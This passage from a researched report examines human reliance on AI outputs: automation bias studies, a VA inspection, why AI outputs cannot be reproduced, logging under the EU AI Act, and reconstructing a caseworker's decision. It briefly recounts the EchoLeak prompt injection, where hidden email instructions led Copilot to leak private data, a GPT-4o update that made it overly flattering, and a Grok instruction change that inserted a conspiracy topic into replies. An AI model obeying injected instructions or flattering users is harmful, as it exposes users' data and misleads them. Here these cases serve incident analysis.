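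### Evidence that people weigh the cost

If the rule is roughly right, people should rely on AI less when checking takes less effort or mistakes have worse consequences. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with mazes and simulated AI advice. Earlier studies had found that explaining an AI system's answers did not stop people from accepting wrong ones. In these experiments, explanations did help when the maze was hard, because following the explanation was then easier than solving the maze unaided. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when correct answers earned a larger bonus. Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that overreliance is at least partly "a strategic choice". The experiments predate the chatbots now in use, and anyone with enough patience can verify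 the answer to a maze.

Newer work on chatbots supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. One participant in the *Calibrated Trust* survey said that verification became more likely "the greater the impact of an incorrect answer", and also when the answer seemed illogical or lay beyond the participant's own knowledge. This is a self-report, and people may behave differently when they are busy.

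*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded how people checked a chatbot's answers when different groups saw different displays of its uncertainty. Participants answered questions with the chatbot's help and could check its responses through links or their own searches. With a display that rated the answer as a whole, people did less outside checking when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong, as they should with a useful cue. With a more detailed display, reported reliance on the AI rose from 68% to 74%. The extra information about uncertainty apparently made the answer look more thorough, and one participant in that group saw no need to verify because the tool seemed to have summarised everything important.

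### How much evidence justifies overruling the machine?

The rule covers a person who has not yet checked the AI's output, but often the person has checked it and disagrees. Woods and Cook ask how much evidence someone needs that a machine expert is wrong before disregarding its evaluation and proceeding on their own. They leave the question open, but the answer depends partly on how accurate the person and the machine usually are.

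Suppose a radiologist working alone reads 80% of mammograms correctly and believes that an AI system errs on one in twelve. If their mistakes are unrelated, then when they disagree and one of them is right, she should expect the AI to be right about 73% of the time. Deferring makes sense unless the image is much clearer to her than most. But if the AI really errs on 30% of images, she is right in 63% of such disagreements, and deferring is a mistake she cannot detect.

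The numbers for the machine in this example come from a real experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system. Someone with no prior opinion who noticed this would estimate the error rate at 1/12, using the caseworker's formula. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

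The experimenters had taught these radiologists to trust the system and then changed how accurate it was, so some deference was reasonable. But the image was in front of them and judging it was their job, so checking took almost no extra effort. Radiologists with long experience still got more than half of the 12 images wrong, though some of the images must have been fairly clear to them. A sensible estimate of the system's accuracy can hardly explain all of those errors.

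Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it persists with new AI tools and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people never consult easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. The effort of checking can explain the weak form but not the strong one, since someone who already has the contrary evidence saves no effort by ignoring it. A belief that the machine is usually more accurate than they are might explain the strong form.

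AI errors can still mislead trained users. From June to August 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as the usual medical resources. Half received sound recommendations throughout. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

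Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The sound-advice group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

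The trial clearly shows that physicians made worse diagnoses when the advice was worse. It is less clear how much harm the bad advice did, because the comparison group received good advice on all six cases and no group worked without AI. Part of the gap may therefore be help that the second group missed. The physicians also had no reason from earlier experience to expect that half of the answers would be wrong. By contrast, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%), while in 477 readings pathologists with AI help replaced a wrong diagnosis with a correct one. Doctors who learned to trust AI by using a tool like that would have good reason for their trust, but they would still do badly in an experiment with many planted errors.

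### Checks that fail

A person who relies on a false answer may still have checked it. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. They find that nearly every experiment measures reliance, but many do not measure scepticism or verification. When an experiment records only reliance, its results do not show whether people never doubted the answer, doubted it but did not check it, or looked for confirmation and thought they had found it.

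Physicians in a study of skin disease often found confirmation when they checked an AI's answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites sources for its answers. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each, first alone. The physicians then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

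On the whole, the physicians used CORA selectively. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time, and when they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. If they had deferred blindly, the second figure would have been close to zero. But their resistance to wrong answers depended on how they judged the sources. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did.

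Chanda and colleagues rightly treat this as a safety risk, but their counts show that it was also a reasonable bet. In 219 cases, the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases (84%) where the physician saw a supporting source, so giving way was usually the better choice. It was also right in 50 of the 75 cases where the physician saw no support, but physicians adopted its answer in only 17 of those 50. Judged by accuracy alone, they trusted unsupported answers too little. The percentages would probably differ in a clinic, because the counts are small, the questions were test items with one correct answer, and the researchers did not assign the support at random.

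In terms of the rule, the physicians did check, but d was low for the errors that mattered, because reading a source that seems to support a wrong answer does not reveal the error. An investigator who finds that someone opened a cited source and still relied on the output should read the source as that person would have read it before deciding that they were careless.

People also deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. This was true of physicians as well as the general public. The physicians who used CORA had already committed to an answer, which may have helped them resist. The caseworker reads her summaries without forming her own view of the file, so she has nothing that could conflict with them.

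### How organisations supply the belief

People rarely form their view of a tool alone. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita define automation bias to include organisations, which can also favour a system's output despite contradictory information. An organisation passes its trust on to staff by approving a tool, running training sessions on it or setting targets that assume it works.

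The VA OIG report, from June 2026, shows this process at the blunt end of a large health service. The VA gave its clinical staff two general chat tools to use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Staff were clearly interested in the tools, as one internal discussion site about them had 10,997 active users over 90 days. The inspectors examined 135 prompts that staff had shared in an app and classed 79 as clinical, mostly for drafting notes and summarising patients' care.

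VA leaders told the inspectors that the tools were comparable to search engines and stressed the responsibility of individual users. The inspectors called the analogy flawed because a search engine finds links to websites, while these tools produce new text, such as a draft entry for a medical record. Neither tool could search the web at the time of the review, although the VA has since reported that Copilot Chat can.

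The inspectors interviewed leaders, and their report does not show that anyone told doctors and nurses the analogy, so the analogy is evidence of what people at the blunt end believed. That belief still mattered for staff, since the VA did not classify the chat tools as "high-impact", the category that requires testing before use, continuing monitoring and adequate training. The VA did apply those safeguards to Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, much the same work that staff were asking the chat tools to do.

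A VA doctor would have seen an approved tool with official tip sheets, regular presentations, and thousands of colleagues discussing it. She could reasonably assume that someone had tested it for clinical notes. But one VA AI leader told the inspectors that the two tools were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions." The inspectors used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents, and compared its output with the originals. Checking was clearly worth the effort because they had the originals and an error in a published report would have embarrassed them.

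The leaders had reasons too. They said they had put quick access to the tools ahead of safeguards they thought impractical, and one said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." A 2025 Office of Management and Budget memorandum on US federal agencies' use of AI had directed them to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements, but it also required precautions in proportion to the risk. The inspectors thought the leaders had neglected the second requirement.

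*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) describes the technical side of the hazard, which is literal-minded automation. A literal-minded system cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, so it can act correctly by its own model and still do harm. Researchers have warned about this for more than 70 years, and Dekker and Woods think the danger is growing as organisations deploy systems with more autonomy and authority.

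The caseworker's system could fail in this way if it applied last year's rules to this year's claims, or summarised the file of another claimant with the same name. The summary would be consistent with everything the system had been given, and nothing in its wording would reveal the mistake. At present she can open the file and check. If the office let the system approve payments itself, she would have no chance to check, and it would no longer make sense to ask why she didn't.

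An organisation's own records can also fail to show AI errors. The VA's system for reporting medical errors and near misses receives about 180,000 submissions a year, but inspectors who searched it found no mention of AI. The system had no category for AI, and staff could not identify which records a chat tool had helped to write. A safety manager might file an incident under what happened to the patient without learning that AI was involved. Leaders reassured by the empty search would have made the same mistake as the caseworker, with far more cases and perhaps an even smaller chance of noticing an error. After the inspectors' warning in January 2026, the VA began work on adding an AI category to the system.

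## Why can an AI output often not be produced again, and what records would replace it?

An organisation may learn that an AI output contributed to a failure but no longer have the output. An obvious first step is a re-run, which means giving the AI system the same or a similar input again. But chatbots often answer the same question differently, and the model, its instructions and the documents it searched may all have changed since. An investigator who overlooks this may take a different answer as a sign that the person who relied on the output misremembered it or is making excuses.

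### Chance and rounding

Much of the variation is deliberate. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, with higher scores making a token more likely. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the usual formula for the probability of token i:

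P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the token's score, the sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.7, the probabilities become about 77% and 23%, and as the temperature approaches 0, the model picks the more likely token almost every time.

Small chances of a different word add up over a long answer. If each token in a 300-token answer had a 99% chance of being reproduced, the whole answer would have about a 5% chance. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to two small models. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. This single-author study counted any change in wording as a difference, so many of the answers may have meant the same thing. But an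 investigator sometimes needs the exact wording, for example to see whether a sentence was inside quotation marks.

Setting the temperature to 0 should remove chance, because the software then always picks the token with the highest score. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes giving an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. Asking once more would therefore have had at most a 7.8% chance of reproducing a particular answer. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

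The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of figures, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230 twice and ends with 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more figures, but a language model does so many additions that small rounding differences can still change its output.

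The order of addition depends on other people's use of the service. To use its chips efficiently, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips divide up long sums. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab found that the same multiplication on the same data always gave exactly the same result, although engineers often blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. If the server received the same batch of requests again, it would repeat its answers exactly, but neither a user nor an investigator can control the other requests.

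Usually the rounding makes no difference, because one token is far more probable than the others. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several chips, batch sizes and models, and found that the variation was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small early differences in models that reason at length before answering can grow into different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy. A re-run may therefore give a correct answer to a question that the system originally got wrong.

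Thinking Machines Lab also fixed the problem by making the chips add in the same order whatever the batch size, after which all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a server took 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix and 26 seconds without it. A hospital or bank that runs its own model could accept the delay to get repeatable answers, but people using an ordinary chatbot have no such setting. Even with the fix, an investigator needs the same model and exactly the same input to reproduce an answer.

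### A different model or a different input

Companies can replace a model without changing its name. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists such silent updates among the reasons identical requests get different answers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model overly flattering. OpenAI could only suggest afterwards that several changes, each beneficial when considered alone, might have combined to cause this. Someone who asked GPT-4o about a business plan that week may have received much warmer encouragement than an investigator would get from another version.

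Developers eventually retire their models. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can still run it. Otherwise only the developer can run it, and only if it kept a copy of the weights.

An unchanged model can answer the same question differently if the rest of its input has changed. The input is everything the system received when it produced an output, and the user's question may be a small part of it. Most chatbots also receive hidden instructions from the company that runs them. Ezell and colleagues describe a May 2025 change to the hidden instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok that led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users saw only their own question and a strange reply. Once a company removes such an instruction, the same question gets an ordinary answer, and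 a user who truthfully reports the earlier reply may seem to have invented it.

Many systems also search the web or a company's documents before answering. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that looks up a customer's order history and usually gives good personalized advice. Sometimes a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup, and the agent gives generic advice instead. If an investigator tries the agent when there are few requests, the lookup works and the advice is good. Document collections change too, and people are especially likely to correct a misleading policy page after it has caused a failure.

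Some chatbots also store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. Suppose a chatbot has stored that a user is a children's nurse, and she asks it for the usual dose of a drug without mentioning a child's age. It may give her a child's dose but give the adult dose to an investigator who asks the same question from a new account. Earlier messages in the same conversation also affect the answer. If someone repeated Benj Edwards's last question to ChatGPT without the blog post he had pasted in, ChatGPT would not have the text he was asking about.

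Retyping a question from memory makes an AI output even harder to reproduce. Nicholson found that at temperature 0, the number of distinct answers one model gave equaled 24% of the number of runs when the prompt stayed the same, and 57% when the prompts were reworded without changing their meaning.

Finally, the conversation may no longer be available. Users delete chats, or use a personal account that their employer can't open. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for detected violations of its usage policies or legal requirements. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Under a 30-day rule, the record of a conversation is already deleted if an error is discovered three months later.

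| Cause | What happens in a re-run | Record that would preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The software draws different words | The exact output |
| Rounding that varies with server load | A near-tie between two words goes the other way | The exact output |
| Model updated or retired | Another model answers, or none does | The exact version and date, the developer's change log, and a stored copy of the model |
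| Hidden instructions changed | The model follows different instructions | The full instructions in use at the time |
| Search results or documents changed | The model works from different sources | Copies of the retrieved passages, and any failed searches |
| Stored memory or personalisation | The model knows different facts about the user | The stored facts and earlier messages that the system added |
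| Conversation deleted or never saved | Nobody knows what to ask again | A copy made at the time and kept outside the chat account |

### Three levels of record

Organisations that do keep records of AI use keep very different amounts of detail. The most useful distinction is between these levels:

- **The exact output**, word for word, as the person received it.
- **The full model input with the model version**, including the parts that the user never saw.
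- **Only the fact that a tool was used**, from a billing record, a browser history or a line in a form.

To explain a person's decision, the investigator mainly needs the exact output. If ChatGPT put its paraphrase of the blog post in quotation marks, Edwards's mistake was trusting the tool, but if it plainly offered a summary, his mistake was losing track of what his notes contained. The exact output would help the investigator choose between these explanations, which call for different remedies.

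The full model input helps to explain why the system went wrong, and it can correct a false impression of the person. In the nurse's case, the output alone would show a child's dose, and she might seem careless for not noticing it. The stored note about her job would show a plausible reason the system gave that dose. The input also includes the user's own messages, which are often the best evidence of what the person wanted. But the input can't replace a record of the output, because sampling and rounding can produce many answers from the same input.

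A record that someone used a tool shows only that an AI system may have been involved. An investigator could use it to decide whom to interview and which other documents to examine. Some organisations, including the VA, don't have even this record.

### What Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep

Ezell and colleagues make the fullest proposal for keeping such records. It concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and payment systems. Incident reports would contain information that is safe to share, while developers and the organisations using their agents would keep more and give it to investigators on request. The information falls into three categories.

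*Activity logs* cover every input and output of the agent and its components. They include the user's prompts, the hidden instructions, web pages and other outside material, the model's written reasoning, and its responses and actions. Ezell and colleagues also want timestamps and anonymised identifiers for the user and the session, so that an investigator can put the records in order.

*System documentation and access* covers the exact version of the model and system, the temperature, and the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. The seed alone would not be enough to reproduce an output, because it does not control rounding. Developers would also log each new version's changes to the training data, the methods and the surrounding software. After a severe incident, they might have to let investigators work with the same version of the model under the same conditions.

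*Tool information* covers which tools the agent could use, what it tried to do with them, what they returned and which errors occurred. It also covers any information a tool held for personalisation, and the tool's state before and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. These records would show that the support agent's lookup was blocked, which a reader could not tell from the advice alone.

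Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show the value of these records. Attackers could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private information, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Public descriptions left out the details needed to explain why Copilot complied. It may have failed to tell the attacker's commands from the user's requests, or it may have distinguished them and followed the commands anyway. Ezell and colleagues say that the logs and the model's reasoning would help decide between these explanations, but they caution that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

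Their framework explains the agent's conduct. It sorts causes into the way developers built the system, the conditions in which it worked, and what they call cognitive errors, in which the agent fails to notice, understand, decide or act properly. Ezell and colleagues drew on methods for analysing human error, but the person using the agent appears mainly as the source of its instructions. An investigator studying that person's reliance would also need to know:

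- what the screen displayed, which may differ from what the model generated if the interface folds away long passages or puts sources behind a link;
- how long the answer stayed on the screen, and whether the person scrolled to the end;
- which sources the person opened, and what they checked outside the tool;
- what they copied, and where they put it.

These omissions are reasonable in a framework about agents, but they could distort an investigation that uses only that framework. Investigators might explain in detail why the system produced a false answer but say about the person only that he failed to check it. Despite extensive technical evidence about the system, they would be attributing an error to him without explaining why he relied on the answer.

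The missing information can often be obtained. In the experiment on uncertainty displays described earlier, researchers recorded whether people followed links or ran their own searches. At work, the developer usually can't see what a user does in other programs, but the employer's document system may show when a paragraph appeared and whether anyone edited it. The investigator therefore has to request records from at least two organisations before either deletes them.

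### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. For most systems the article does not list what the logs must contain, so a company could perhaps comply without keeping the text of every answer.

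The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Logs for these systems must include at least the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An investigator would learn who checked a match, but would still have to find out how they checked it.

The Act requires both providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work, to keep logs. Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces this rule in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence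 gaps SMEs will miss* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP also observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover the AI systems concerned.

None of these duties applies yet. For many systems, they would have started on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them days before that date, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of those standards had appeared, on quality management. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments, which set these dates:

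| High-risk system | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in employment, education, credit or law enforcement | From 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, for example medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already in use that are intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without such a change |

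The amendments did not change the logging articles, but they allow the Commission to limit some duties, including the provider's logging duties, for AI in certain regulated products where other EU law gives equal or better protection.

A benefits office in the EU that used AI summaries to decide claims would probably have a high-risk system, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. If the system was in use before December 2027 and its design did not change significantly, the office could have until August 2030 to comply. An investigator looking into a wrongly refused claim in 2029 might therefore find no logs, and the office might not have broken any logging rule.

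Most everyday uses of general chatbots fall outside these duties. Extracting quotations for a news article, summarising a meeting, drafting a letter to a client and a lawyer's search for cases to cite are not on the high-risk list. The Act also exempts people from deployer duties when their use is purely personal, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act. But a business that turns a general chatbot into a tool for, say, ranking job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system, with the provider's duties.

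The AI Office, the EU body that supervises the largest AI companies, has a new power that applies to some general chatbots. It can order a company whose system runs on its own general-purpose model to retain data needed to check compliance with the Act. Such an order can't restore a conversation that the company has already deleted, and the Office would be unlikely to issue one to explain a false quotation.

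Insurers may have a stronger interest in ordinary failures. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims involving AI agents. A company that expected to make such a claim would have a financial reason to keep records that no law requires. But a reporter's unchecked sentence will seldom lead to a major claim.

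### Objections to keeping logs

Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping complete logs, because people put other people's secrets into chatbots. A doctor's log may contain a patient's history, and a reporter's may identify a confidential source. A full model input is more revealing than an output, since it can include retrieved files and stored facts unrelated to the question. Ezell and colleagues accept that developers have to weigh complete logs against privacy and storage costs. They suggest redacted versions for incident reports, and a default retention period that developers could extend when an investigation begins or an agent does riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions.

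That approach suits failures that surface quickly. For slower ones, users would do better to save the one output they relied on, next to the work it went into. This takes a few seconds and exposes much less than a log of every conversation. It might also have prevented the Ars Technica error. If Edwards had pasted the text into his notes under the heading "from ChatGPT", he would have had a reason to look at the blog again before publishing. The weakness is that people have to remember to do it, and someone ill and hurrying to finish is more likely to forget.

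Logs can also be used to watch staff. The information missing from Ezell and colleagues' framework is the most intrusive to collect, because recording what people open and how long they look at it means monitoring them all day. A manager could use the same data to rank employees by speed or to find grounds for dismissal. Staff who expected this might switch to personal accounts, leaving the employer with no record. An employer that wants useful logs should therefore decide in advance who may open them and for what purpose. In particular, it should decide whether records collected for a safety investigation, which aims to prevent a recurrence, may later be used in a conduct investigation, which decides whether to sanction someone. Staff will reasonably doubt a promise that the employer can withdraw after a serious failure.

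People who know that someone may read their prompts may write them with that reader in mind. They might add "please make sure this is accurate" to every request, which looks careful but doesn't check anything, or ask their naive questions somewhere else. An investigator should allow for this when reading prompts. Prompts still have an advantage over interviews, because people wrote them before they knew the outcome.

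Storage cost is a weaker objection for text. If 500 employees each receive 40 answers of 1,000 words a day, at about 6 kilobytes an answer, a year of 250 working days produces 30 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Saving the full inputs as well would add about 4 terabytes a year if each contained the equivalent of 800 kilobytes of text, and agents that save pictures of every web page they visit would need much more. The larger expense is likely to be protecting the records, finding the right ones and removing private details before anyone reads them.

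### What a log cannot show

Even a complete log shows only what was available to a person. Suppose a chatbot's answer ran to 1,200 words and mentioned in the ninth paragraph that it had not been able to open one of the sources. The log would be proof that the sentence was there, but not that the user could have been expected to notice it. Better logs could make investigations less fair, because investigators would have more overlooked warnings to list, as the manufacturer did after the Cali crash.

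Timings help mostly by ruling things out. If the 1,200-word answer was on the screen for 30 seconds, she can't have read all of it, because that would take five minutes at 240 words a minute. If it was there for an hour, she may have studied every line or left her desk. A record that she opened a cited source shows that she made some attempt to check the answer, but not which paragraph she read or how she understood it.

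## How can investigators rebuild what the person saw, knew and wanted?

To find out how someone understood an AI output, an investigator has to combine the surviving records with the person's own account. Dekker proposes doing this in five steps. The investigator sets out the events in the language of the work, divides them into episodes, finds out how the world looked in each one, and identifies the person's goals, attention and knowledge. The last step is to explain the person's conduct in psychological terms.

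Dekker chose this order because investigators tend to jump from a detail to a diagnosis. They might report that pilots misjudged how fast they were closing on another aircraft, and conclude that they had lost "situation awareness". Nobody can check that conclusion, because the report has no steps between the detail and the concept. "She approved the payment because of automation bias" has the same fault. If investigators build up to the concept in steps, a reader who disagrees can dispute a particular step.

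Dekker's examples come mostly from aviation, where flight recorders preserve much of the evidence. The invented example of the benefits caseworker can show how the steps work when the most important piece of evidence is missing.

### Events in the language of the work

Suppose the caseworker approved a payment of £1,000 to a claimant who had taken a second job. The claimant had reported the job in a letter, which was on page 31 of a 38-page file. Three weeks later, a routine comparison with tax records exposed the overpayment. The caseworker says that the AI summary did not mention the second job. The office's system writes a summary whenever someone opens a claim and deletes it when they close the claim, so nobody can look. The investigator collects what is left:

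| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | The manager tells the team that 40 renewals are due by Friday | Email |
| 14:02 | The caseworker opens the claim, and the system displays a summary | Access log |
| 14:03 | She opens the application form for 20 seconds | Access log |
| 14:03 | The line "Employment: one employer, £610 a month" appears in her decision note | Edit history |
| 14:04 | A colleague asks her to take a 14:15 appointment. She replies, "Fine, just finishing a straightforward renewal" | Staff messages |
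| 14:05 | She approves the payment | Access log |
| 14:06 | She opens the next claim, and the system deletes the summary | Access log |

Her colleagues would use the same words to describe these events. Dekker wants as little psychological vocabulary as possible at this stage, because even terms like "decision making" and "diagnosis" cover a lot of behaviour, and people easily mistake them for insight. "Failed to check the file" doesn't belong in the table either, because it is another way of saying that she could have checked.

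Dekker suggests looking for actions, for signs in remarks or behaviour that people had begun to see things differently, and for changes in whatever they were managing. Automation makes some of these changes by itself. In this case, the system wrote the summary without being asked and later deleted it. An investigator should also record any update to the AI tool, particularly if the staff did not know about it.

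People's actions respond to what they see and also change what they see next. Dekker points out that investigators can therefore use records of what people did to fill gaps in the record of what they saw, and vice versa. If the caseworker copied from the lost summary, her note is evidence of what the summary contained.

### Episodes

Every event has earlier causes, but an account has to start somewhere. Dekker suggests starting with the first action or assessment close to the accident that set the sequence in motion, and explaining why the account starts there. Here that could be the opening of the claim at 14:02. As background, investigators still need to look into the manager's email and the office's decision not to keep summaries.

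The colleague's message at 14:04 divides the work on the claim into two episodes. The caseworker was reading before it arrived and finishing up afterwards, with an appointment eleven minutes away. The words "one employer" were already in her note when the message arrived, but an investigator who merged the two episodes could easily miss this and write that she skipped the letter because she was rushing to the appointment. If the access log shows that most of her recent renewals took two to four minutes, then three minutes was her normal pace and the appointment explains very little. The backlog in the manager's email may still matter, because it affected the whole day.

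### What was on the screen

For the third step, investigators of an air crash usually have graphs of speed, height and engine settings. Dekker complains that they often stop there and never systematically connect the graphs to what people did. Someone investigating the caseworker's decision has a more basic problem, because the main display no longer exists. Investigators can use four substitutes, which differ greatly in value.

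The best evidence of what the person saw is a surviving copy or quotation of the AI output, which may be in a screenshot, email, printout or note. If the edit history shows that the employment line appeared in the note all at once, she probably pasted it from the summary, which would mean the summary did list one employer. But a quotation is evidence only for the part quoted, and another sentence in the summary may have mentioned a letter about work. Her phrase "straightforward renewal" is weaker evidence because it records her interpretation of the summary, not its wording.

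A log comes next. A complete log would contain more of the summary than her note does, but her note is also evidence of what she noticed. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses the term for any record generated when someone uses an AI system, so a log may not include the output. A log without the output is mainly useful for supplying the input for a re-run.

Investigators should ask for logs first, before suppliers delete them. Ezell and colleagues mention that people reporting a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's identifier, which lets the company find the right records. An office that uses an outside supplier could routinely record these identifiers.

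The third substitute is a re-run under the same conditions, with the same model version, file, hidden instructions and settings. Usually only the supplier can arrange this, either on site or through a special connection for investigators, as Ezell and colleagues suggest. Even then, chance and rounding can change the answer. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recording system for AI agents, calls a re-run "a new experiment, not a reproduction."

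The weakest substitute is a re-run under changed conditions, such as with a newer model or a question retyped from memory. If the new model also leaves out the letter, that is some evidence that such tools can make this omission. If it includes the letter, the investigator has learned almost nothing, because the supplier may have fixed the fault since then.

### What 30 re-runs can prove

Suppose the supplier still has the old version and runs it 30 times on the claimant's file. All 30 summaries mention the second job. An investigator might conclude that the caseworker is wrong about what she saw.

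If an error has probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability that N runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ᴺ

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses this formula to show that a model that is sometimes right will almost certainly give a correct answer if it is run enough times. The formula also applies to errors. If the system omits the second job 4% of the time, the chance that a 30-run test will find no omissions is 0.96³⁰, or about 29%.

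The investigator can also ask how high the error rate could be, given 30 clean runs. The usual answer is the rate at which so many clean runs would have only a 5% chance:

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

The 30 clean runs are consistent with a system that omits the second job almost one time in ten, which is the upper 95% limit. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also reports one-sided limits of this kind where no failure occurred. The investigator would need 74 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error if the true error rate were 4%, and 299 clean runs to lower the limit to 1%.

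Researchers who test models for unsafe answers face the same problem. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5% of runs even at temperature 0, but its estimates were close to zero with only a few runs. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the estimates settled after roughly 20 to 50 runs of each prompt. That many runs is reasonable for fairly common failures but too few for rare ones. Even 50 runs without a failure leave an upper limit of 5.8% on the failure rate, and the *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* study counted only 8 failures in 100,000 runs of one model.

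A low error rate for the tool is also weaker evidence against the caseworker than it looks, because the investigation began with a wrong payment. Suppose that nothing from the summary had survived. If investigators started with the same beliefs about the tool as the caseworker did, then after 30 clean runs the chance of an omission would be 1/32, or about 3%. Suppose also that she overlooks a job that the summary plainly states 2% of the time. In 1,000 files like this one, the summary would omit the job in about 31, and she would overlook it in about 19 of the others. Since one of these errors must have happened, an omission would still be the more likely explanation.

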